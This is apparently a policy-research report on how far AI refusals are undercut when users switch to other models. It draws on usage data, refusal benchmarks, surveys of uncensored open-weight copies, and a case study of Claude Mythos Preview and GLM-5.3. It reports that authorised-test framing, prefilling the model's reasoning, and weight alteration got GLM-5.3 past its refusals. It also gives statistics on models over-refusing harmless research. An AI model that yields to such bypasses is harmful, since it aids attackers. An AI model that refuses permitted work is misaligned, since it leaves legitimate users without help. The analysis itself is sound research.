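Open-weight models still accounted for only 8.6% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, while Anthropic took 65% of spending with 30% of the tokens. Neither spending nor token counts are a good guide to a safety choice. Long-running automated agents use enormous numbers of tokens, and expensive models dominate spending, but a person who gets an answer to one dangerous question adds almost nothing to either.

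The 90% discount also shrinks near the frontier, so a refused user who needs the strongest open-weight model should expect to save less. Taboga reports that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,753 on Claude Opus 4.8, which had a comparable score. Kimi K3 was 35% cheaper but produced text at little more than half the speed. GLM-5.2 cost $712 but scored lower.

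### Switching within and between groups

For a closed developer, it matters whether departing users go to another closed model, which may have similar safeguards, or to an open-weight one. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated where departing users go from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data ending in February 2026. Individual models' prices rarely change, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices do change, partly because customers switch between the models within each product.

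Lisk then estimated cross-elasticities, which measure how much demand for one product rises when the price of another rises by 1%. The average was 0.126 for two products of the same type and 0.008 for an open-weight product and a closed one, so substitution was about 15 times as strong within a type as between types. If the price of one closed product rose by 10%, demand for another closed product would rise by about 1.3%, and demand for an open-weight product by less than 0.1%.

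Lisk's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 10 to 49. The estimate also depends on the share of demand outside OpenRouter, which nobody observes. Lisk assumed that share was half. Assuming a third changes the ratio only slightly, but assuming 60% raises it to about 52, and the model breaks down at two thirds.

Lisk's model also allows only two groups, open and closed. Most cheap models are open-weight, so a divide between cheap and expensive models could look like a divide between open and closed ones. Vercel's data favour that interpretation, because its customers seem to decide how capable a model a task needs and then choose by price. In July 2026, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half while DeepSeek's more than tripled, even though Google's models are closed and DeepSeek's are open-weight.

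Share prices offer some support for Lisk. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Z.ai fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax by 17%, according to Taboga. Futures linked to Anthropic fell by 2% and those linked to OpenAI by 5%. Investors apparently expected Kimi K3 to take customers mainly from other Chinese developers of open-weight models. But over the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely and fighting resumed between the US and Iran, so Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the release.

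### Where a withdrawn model's users would go

The diversion ratio converts such patterns into numbers of people. Suppose that 1,000 people each use one of five suppliers. Supplier A has 40% of them, roughly the share that Anthropic and Google each reached on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. A, B and C sell closed models, while D and E offer open-weight ones. All the numbers are illustrative.

If A withdraws and its 400 users spread out in proportion to the other suppliers' market shares, B receives 20/60 of them, or 133, so the diversion ratio from A to B is 33%. Now suppose that users prefer the type of model they had before, so closed suppliers attract 15 times as many of them per point of market share. B's 20 points then count as 300 and C's 10 count as 150, while D and E still count as 20 and 10. B receives 300/480 of the users, or 250, and the diversion ratio rises to 62.5%.

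| New supplier | Share before A withdraws | A's users, spreading by market share | A's users, preferring the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (closed) | 20% | 133 | 250 |
| C (closed) | 10% | 67 | 125 |
| D (open-weight) | 20% | 133 | 17 |
| E (open-weight) | 10% | 67 | 8 |

If all four remaining suppliers accept the requests A now refuses, all 400 users still get help, and their preference for closed models affects only who provides it. If B and C refuse the same requests as A, the first supplier users turn to helps 200 of them when they spread by market share, but only 25 when they prefer closed models. The other 375 have to try again or give up. A closed developer's refusal is therefore more effective when its users prefer closed models and its closed rivals refuse too.

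Some users will not look for a replacement. If a quarter of A's users give up immediately, the diversion ratio from A to B falls from 33% to 25% in the first case. If B and C refuse, the number of users who get help at the first attempt falls from 200 to 150, or from 25 to 19 if users prefer closed models.

The weight of 15 comes from Lisk's estimate, which applies to small price changes. A complete withdrawal might lead more people to switch between open and closed models than this estimate implies, especially after a second refusal. The provider of a replacement model may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who switches. According to Taboga, Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. If the replacement is an open-weight model, other hosts may be able to serve the remaining users.

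### Price changes and refusals

Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host's price for an open-weight model rises by 1%, the number of tokens it processes for that model falls by about 1.1%. Many of the customers it loses get the same model from another host. Sometimes OpenRouter's software switches them automatically, because it can choose hosts partly by price. The estimate is therefore little evidence of whether customers would accept a different model, and it does not measure how they respond to refusals.

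Lisk's estimate covers switching between different companies' products. In that estimate, a 1% price rise reduces demand for a product by about 0.8%, or by 1.1% under another assumption about the size of the market. But the customers who leave after a small price rise are those who already found an alternative almost as good, while a refusal stops everyone who makes that kind of request, including people who would have paid much more.

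A security company whose usual model refuses 2% of its requests can send only those to a second model. Such partial switching is hard to detect in market shares. If a supplier that handles 30% of all tokens refused 2% of its work and lost every refused task to rivals, its share would fall by only 0.6 points. By comparison, Anthropic's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell by about two points in July 2026, when many customers were moving to cheaper models.

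OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. They don't have to sign up with another company, and they can choose a fallback model for their software to use if the first fails. Programming accounts for nearly half of their tokens and roleplay for about 15%. As Fradkin points out, the data exclude people who use ChatGPT through its own app, as well as some popular programming tools. If OpenRouter's customers seldom switch in a given situation, most other people probably switch even less.

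Clark passes on reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash needs more specific instructions than Anthropic's models, so developers who switch to it may have to rewrite their prompts. DeepSeek's own service keeps customers' data and uses it for training. Western hosts that do not train on customers' data charge about twice as much, but still far less than a leading closed model costs.

### Using several models

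Multihoming, or using several models, is common among the apps that Fradkin studied. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent large amounts of work to models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Two apps for chatting with fictional characters also each sent large amounts of work to several models, though not the same ones as the coding apps. But each of an app's many users may rely on a single model.

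Demirer and colleagues used firm-level data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used one model for more than 90% of their work. The researchers conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting with the other models.

Almost all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI. A firm that used three models may therefore have used only one developer's models, and a safety choice by OpenAI could have affected all three. Azure does not record what a firm buys elsewhere, so some firms that seem to use one model may also have had an account with Anthropic or Google. The share of firms using models from several developers could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

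Vercel's customers change models often. Among thousands of teams with substantial use in both June and July 2026, three in four moved at least a tenth of their work to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. These figures include moves between models from the same developer. OpenAI's customers, for example, sent 85% of their additional tokens to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

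A firm that gives a second developer only 5% of its work already has the account, contract and code it needs to send that developer a request the first one refuses. The share of firms with a working second supplier is therefore a better indicator of firms' ability to get around refusals than how evenly they divide their work.

### People who stay with one service

Someone who uses a chatbot through its own app has much more to lose by switching. The obstacles Taboga lists include the history of past conversations, the personal settings built on that history and connections to other software. An employee may have no choice if the employer has approved only one service. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that will sign a contract, accept liability and document how it handles data. Model weights alone come with none of this, but a company that hosts the model may provide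 it.

Large savings can overcome the obstacles to switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Savings of that size give a company a strong incentive to rebuild its software, but a person whose chatbot declines one question a month has much less reason to switch.

A developer with many settled users can therefore shape ordinary use without being a pivotal supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person uses one chatbot, that every chatbot can answer a certain type of question, and that 90% of people who meet a refusal do not try another service. If a chatbot with 40% of all users starts refusing that type of question, 36% of the people who ask it go without an answer, even though other chatbots still provide one. The figure is 0.9% if the chatbot has 1% of users.

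The remaining 10% probably include most of the people determined to do harm, so the same refusal may do little against deliberate misuse.

According to Taboga, OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, so its choices probably have the widest effect on ordinary use. The size of that effect depends on how many people use a second chatbot and how many open it after a refusal. The records from OpenRouter, Azure and Vercel don't measure either number, because they cover software that calls models rather than people who move between apps.

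### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares users affected by one supplier's tighter rules with similar unaffected users, before and after the change. Without that comparison, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of new releases, price cuts and rapid market growth.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July 2026 after US export controls had made it unavailable for three weeks. Vercel observed that daily use recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before. Some earlier users must therefore have stayed away or used it less. However, Fable 5 had gone on sale only in June, so those users had little time to come to depend on it, and some might have moved on after a brief trial even without the suspension.

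Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would give a model to some users at random and not to others. A developer could come close by applying a new safety filter to a random half of its accounts for the first month. For example, if 20% of the security firms in each half already used a second developer's model, and that share rose to 35% with the filter and 28% without it, the filter would account for 7 percentage points of the increase. If the developer must apply the filter to everyone at once, a researcher could compare its security customers with its translation customers, who would hardly notice the change. That comparison is weaker because a rival might release a better hacking model in the same month, which could also lead security customers to switch.

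Existing records contain some of the data such a study needs. OpenRouter logs which model handled each request, but it classifies only about 0.25% of requests by subject, and Aubakirova and colleagues could not see the requests' text. Azure's records show each firm's use from day to day, but mainly of OpenAI's models. A developer knows which requests it refused but usually not where the user went next. Researchers would need to link a developer's refusals to the same users' later requests elsewhere, with those users' consent. They would also need to check whether the second model finished the task, because token counts do not show this.

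## Refusal tests and surveys of modified models

Refusal tests measure whether models comply with requests, which usage records don't show. Researchers send identical requests to many developers' models and count how often each one refuses. If one model refuses a request, the user gains nothing by switching to an equally capable model that also refuses it.

### The same requests to many models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, a routine part of drug research. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Each model received every request five times. A panel of other AI models classified the responses, and a response counted as a refusal if it declined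 the task or replaced it with a different one.

The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests, with no medical or defensive purpose, which they thought a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A simple program looked for refusal phrases near the start of each response to these requests. The table gives the share of attempts that each model refused, for nine of the 19 models.

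| Model | Harmless proteins | Tightly controlled proteins | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
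| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Across the 141 research requests, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Some of this strictness has little to do with danger, since Kimi K2.6 refused harmless work almost as often as risky work. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every request about tightly controlled proteins, so its successor, Opus 4.7, could become stricter only on other requests. Refusals on harmless proteins rose from 33% with Opus 4.6 to 77% with Opus 4.7. A biologist whom Opus 4.7 refused could take the same work to Grok 4.20, which refused 3% of it. If Grok's answers were good enough, which the test did not measure, that biologist could still get help after Anthropic's change, with some extra effort.

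*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that displaces a superior. Each of 12 American and 12 Chinese models received 768 requests, once each. A quarter of the requests were controls that shifted nobody's power. Another AI model judged the responses, counting one as a refusal only if nothing substantial in it advanced the user's goal. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

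The average refusal rate ranged from 1.3% for the most permissive model to 35.2% for the strictest, but all 24 models refused requests to take power from others more often than requests to gain power at nobody's expense. The refusal rate for power grabs also rose from 14% when the target was one person to 41% when it was a whole society. The developers' models are similar in which kinds of requests they refuse more often, but they differ greatly in how bad a request must be before they refuse it.

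Neither test found that a developer's country predicts how often its models refuse, but with so few models tested, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. A user who switches from an American developer's model to a Chinese developer's may therefore get more refusals or fewer, depending on the developers.

### The share that every model refuses

A user willing to try every model is blocked only when all of them refuse, so the share of blocked requests can't exceed the refusal rate of the most permissive model. In *RefusalBench*, the average refusal rate was 30%, but Llama 3.3 70B refused only one of its roughly 705 attempts, so at most about 0.1% of attempts were refused by all 19 models. In *PowerBench*, the upper limit is 1.3%, or about ten of 768 requests.

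The figure depends heavily on which models the user can reach. Seven of the models in *RefusalBench* refused all 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 72. For a user limited to those eight models, 96% of attempts were refused by every model. If the user can also reach DeepSeek V3.2, which refused one attempt, the share refused by every model falls to at most 1.3%. The availability formula predicts a drop of this kind when even one supplier is permissive.

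These ceilings count even Llama 3.3 70B, an older and much weaker model, as a substitute, and *RefusalBench* did not check whether any answer was correct. For a difficult task, the relevant figure is the share of prompts that every sufficiently capable model refuses, which could be far higher than these ceilings.

Refusal rates also depend on the short instructions that precede each request. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of these instructions. Refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models they retested varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those for the two Anthropic models varied by 7 at most. The three non-Anthropic models had almost never refused under the original instructions, so most of the change must have been towards more refusals. A company that builds a service on a permissive model can apparently make it much stricter by adding a few sentences of instructions,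 but someone who runs the model privately can leave them out.

Strict models will sometimes refuse the same request by coincidence, so the share of requests that every model refuses needs a baseline for comparison. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) provides a way to calculate one. For tasks such as recognising facial expressions, it compares how often every system failed on the same case with how often that would happen if their failures were independent. The actual rate was consistently higher.

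Suppose three chatbots each refuse 20% of a set of requests. If their refusals were independent, all three would refuse the same 0.8% of the set. If all three actually refuse the same 10%, the overlap is more than twelve times what chance would produce. When the first chatbot refuses a request, the other two then both refuse it 50% of the time, instead of 4%.

*FalseReject* (2025), a study of excessive refusals, measured this overlap for pairs of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, so a user turned away by GPT-4.5 would have succeeded with Claude about a third of the time. GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the requests that Claude refused. These models date from early 2025, and comparing two models shows much less than comparing all the models on the market would.

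*BioTIER* (2026) comes closest to giving the share of requests that all current models refuse. It tested 52 models on biological requests, ten times each, and found ten requests that every model refused at least seven times, but only four that every model refused all ten times. The size and significance of its reported correlations are consistent with a set of about 540 requests. If that estimate is right, the share that every model refused would be about 2% by the looser rule and less than 1% by the stricter one. The share would be higher among dangerous requests if the set also includes harmless ones. But the looser rule overstates the barrier, because a model that refuses seven times out of ten helps a user who asks again.

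Nobody seems to have published the full calculation for today's models, comparing the share of requests they all refuse with the share expected by chance. Researchers have studied the same kind of outcome in hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which every language model tested rejected some of the same job applicants. However, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that even using a single algorithm everywhere raises the risk that the same people are excluded everywhere.

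### Where developers agree and where they differ

Developers agree most about weapons that could cause mass casualties. The four requests in *BioTIER* that every model always refused concerned choosing vulnerable targets, details of facilities, and getting around official controls. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for requests that divide models, but still found that all of them refused more often on sensitive subjects, such as biological and chemical risks, than on others. Claude 4 Opus refused far more biological requests than the rest because Anthropic had added dedicated filters.

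This agreement has gaps. In *RefusalBench*, the models together refused each of the 15 openly harmful requests in at most 70% of attempts. *BioTIER* may have found universal refusals because its requests mention attacks and evasion in plain terms, which even a permissive model can recognise, whereas *RefusalBench* expressed the harm mainly through the names of proteins and organisms. If so, permissive developers may share the stricter developers' aims but do less to detect harmful requests phrased in technical terms.

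In security research, the difference between developers is much wider. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind models like Opus 4.7, so its results are better evidence of a usable substitute than Llama's low refusal rate. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals also allowed Hugging Face to investigate its break-in.

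How often models refuse political requests varies with the country concerned and the type of request. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. Using an Australian internet address, it asked them for material such as critical pamphlets and limericks. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that, on average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The Oversight Board (2026) found that they largely refused to satirise or justify violence, whichever country was involved.

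The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that ranks models on free expression, concludes that outright refusals on political subjects have become rare. The models it tested were still more reluctant to write social media posts than to discuss an issue. The Oversight Board's requests resemble such posts, so the two organisations' findings are compatible. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused questions about political figures most often when asked in Russian, so a bilingual user might get an answer by asking in another language without changing supplier.

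An average refusal rate of 34% across ten models doesn't show whether they all refuse the same requests. Users can get around a refusal by switching models only if the models refuse different requests. SpeechMap, a project that asks models to write contentious speech, publishes all its data, so researchers could calculate the share of requests that every model refuses.

The models on sale show that developers disagree about sexual content. Venice.ai, which offers 144 models through one service, sells uncensored models for roleplay and explicit images alongside mainstream ones. If other developers refuse such requests, the main effect is that a different company gets the business.

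### Copies with the refusals removed

Refusal tests measure models as developers release them. Kimi K2.6 refused every openly harmful request in *RefusalBench*, but anyone with its weights can alter it. The security company 10a Labs surveyed such altered models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), using listings published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

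Its researchers searched for 55 telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published, finding 17,727 listings. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were the 3,471 original modified models mentioned earlier, 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models, and 178 sets of training data. No human checked the sorting, and the survey left out other model libraries such as China's ModelScope, so the true total could be higher or lower.

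About 57% of the listings derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama family makes up roughly half of the Western group and Alibaba's Qwen family four fifths of the Chinese group, so each accounts for about 30% of all listings. The Chinese share of new listings rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. The survey attributes the rise to the popularity of Qwen rather than any preference for Chinese models.

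Most of these models are poor substitutes for a leading one. Producers concentrate on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41% of the listings and are at most about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. Modified models also still refuse some requests. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests. The count of 3,471 is therefore weak evidence of how many modified models could do a difficult and dangerous task.

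Production is spread over many people. The survey found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published a single model. The 22 most active made 31% of the originals. After a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them made 36%.

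This concentration gives hosting sites some influence. 10a Labs argues that action against the few large redistributors would affect more of the supply than removing individual producers' pages. One of the three accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey's collection period. 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere, but the survey did not measure whether fewer people downloaded them afterwards.

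The survey also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend modified models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in model production, as Ollama, a program and library for running models at home, became easier to use. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ease of use seems to have affected growth more than the number of models available.

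### Why people choose open models

Avoiding refusals is only one reason to use an open-weight model. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They used software to find relevant topics in more than 50,000 posts from between March 2023 and January 2025, then closely read 134 much-discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

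Members valued control over the model. Some complained that closed services had changed without notice and broken their work. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' data private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Members also objected to refusals they considered paternalistic, and used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic roleplay.

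The same people described serious drawbacks. Installation was confusing, and open models were generally weaker, particularly in languages other than English. Home hardware could also cost more than it saved. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before the savings over using OpenAI's models covered its price.

Lee and colleagues looked for themes rather than counting how many members held each view, so their study cannot show what share of users turned to open models after a refusal. It also leaves out people who tried to run a model and gave up, people who never heard of the option, and most of those who rent open-weight models from a hosting company. Criminals have little reason to explain themselves on a public forum. The sample ends in January 2025, before there were open-weight models only months behind the leading models in hacking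 ability, so newer users may have different motives.

### Could restricting open models make misuse worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models without providing supervised alternatives may move risks instead of reducing them, because people turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor them. Some r/LocalLLaMA members similarly predicted that if trusted sites stopped hosting models, users would download them from strangers, with more risk of malicious files.

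Gomes cites several pieces of evidence. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and programs such as Ollama let people run them where no cloud company can see.

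This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the restrictions' effect. The smuggling evidence concerns limits on chips and the survey concerns employers' bans, both of which differ from withholding a model's weights. Neither compares the amount of evasion with the amount of use the restriction prevented.

A restriction increases misuse only if it displaces more harm than it prevents. Suppose 100 people would try to misuse an open-weight model through a hosting company whose monitoring stops 20 of them, so 80 succeed. If the developer never releases the weights, misuse rises only if more than 80 of the 100 find an unmonitored model that works equally well. If the substitute works half as often, at most 50 succeed and misuse falls. People who would have run the model at home would not have been monitored anyway.

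Gomes is more convincing on how restrictions harm honest users. Many countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, and open weights let them adapt a model locally without sending sensitive data abroad. A restriction can reduce misuse and still leave them worse off overall. He proposes building safeguards into chips while leaving weights widely available, but he acknowledges that existing chips would stay outside such a system for years.

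The findings about convenience and quality are evidence against full displacement. If people who seek out uncensored models prefer the easiest versions to install, casual users will probably give up sooner, and those who persist will often end up with a small model. Hosting sites can make uncensored models harder to obtain by removing copies from search results and ready-made libraries.

Commercial services weaken this deterrent. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, a fiftieth of the price of Claude Fable 5, and customers need not install anything. For requests that a small model can handle, users need little more than the knowledge that such a service exists.

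## Case report: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Small uncensored models can't do the hardest hacking tasks, so a developer that withholds a leading model is more likely to keep those capabilities out of reach. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on widely used software. About 143 days later, anyone could download a Chinese model that nearly matched it on one demanding test. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but by late May open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of those in their software.

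### From April to August

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to more than 40 organisations, which would use it to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined a new defensive programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

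Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at building exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. In one test it linked several flaws in Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, into an attack that would give a hacker full control of a machine.

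OpenAI was finishing a similar model at the time and, according to Axios' source, planned to offer it only through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Later in April it released GPT-5.5. AISI counts the gains in hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has measured, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with new safeguards and gave vetted defenders access to Mythos 5. Eighteen days earlier, the company had written in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models this capable. It had also promised a general release in the near future, so the new safeguards may have been almost ready.

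Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company promised to publish the weights after security assessments, in about two weeks, or around 28 August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the release to August, so it came no more than three days after the 28th.

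| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | More than 40 chosen organisations |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | At most 23 | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 63 | Anthropic's customers, with safeguards |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 | Z.ai's customers and security partners |
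| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | About 143 | Anyone |

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had told Axios in April that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought the alarm about open-weight models was excessive, expected open models to trail closed ones by six to 18 months, a delay he called a blessing in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anyone who planned repairs around either estimate would have had less time than expected.

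Z.ai's own two-week delay in releasing its model's weights did much less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's coding subscriptions and developer service before the weights were released. Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and reserved its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Those controls covered only Z.ai's own service, and, according to Kumari, several developers published altered versions of the weights within days.

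### How close the substitute was

The evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview comes mainly from Anthropic's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. In the test, ExploitBench, the model receives descriptions of 41 real flaws and tries to exploit each one with the usual defences switched on. The 410 attempts amount to ten per flaw if Anthropic divided them evenly. Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes.

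Anthropic also tested the models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of them, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. This took about a day of the model's work and less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

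*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents these results for Anthropic. The company competes with Z.ai, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if the capability is dangerous and a rival has handled it carelessly. CAISI, which has no product to sell, reached a broadly similar estimate of GLM-5.3's ability. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented or grossly exaggerated the results, though it still chose which comparisons to publish.

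The gap is wider on other measures. ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 steps towards running an attacker's code. By Z.ai's own count, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on this scale, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai had at best caught up with Anthropic's April model at building exploits, and was still behind its June model.

Irregular's test of multistage attacks supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios. Even if it succeeded on every attempt at those three, its success rate per attempt would be 23%. Epoch AI lists rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. If Irregular tested all three models on the same scenarios and gave each scenario the same number of attempts, GLM-5.3 trailed both Mythos models. It may have beaten Claude Opus 4.8, whose rate was 16.6%.

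Barry's estimated lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026. By that index, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by August, so the 143 days measure the wait for a model that could do much of the same work and understate how long the full capability was unavailable to the public.

GLM-5.3 was easier to misuse than the closed models that matched it. It refused Anthropic's openly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the same work as an authorised security test. Compliance rose to 92% when they wrote the opening of the model's private reasoning for it. A copy the researchers had altered to remove refusals complied every time. Altering the weights cut refusals from above 90% to 3% or less on two of three benchmarks, and the model kept most of its general scientific ability.

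Anthropic reports that the same techniques failed against its safeguarded Claude models. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' weights, so the comparison partly reflects the choice to keep them closed. Help Net Security reports that even the official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

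It did publish such figures for open-source software, after scanning more than 1,000 projects itself:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Security researchers had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also this severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
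| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 2%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which counts flaws of every severity, gives a similarly low share, with 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported.

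Those counts come from early in the process. Anthropic follows the common convention of giving maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and it expected many more fixes soon. It also acknowledged that maintainers' limited capacity was a lasting problem. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average over completed fixes leaves out the slowest ones.

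At the repair rate in the earlier illustration of delay, maintainers would have fixed about 40% of flaws after 45 days. The open-source figure of 14% is much lower, although many maintainers had received their reports only recently. A maintainer who heard about a flaw after 30 May was still within the 90 days when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. On 22 May, Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed serious flaws to report and thousands of unchecked findings.

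The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust it without details. His first point is right about open-source projects, but Mozilla's 271 fixes show that it doesn't hold for every partner. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since they would help attackers exploit unrepaired flaws, but outsiders could not check the company's claims until the fixes were released.

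It is also unclear how much of the work needed Mythos Preview. Across 21 prominent organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws also rose sharply, so older models with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

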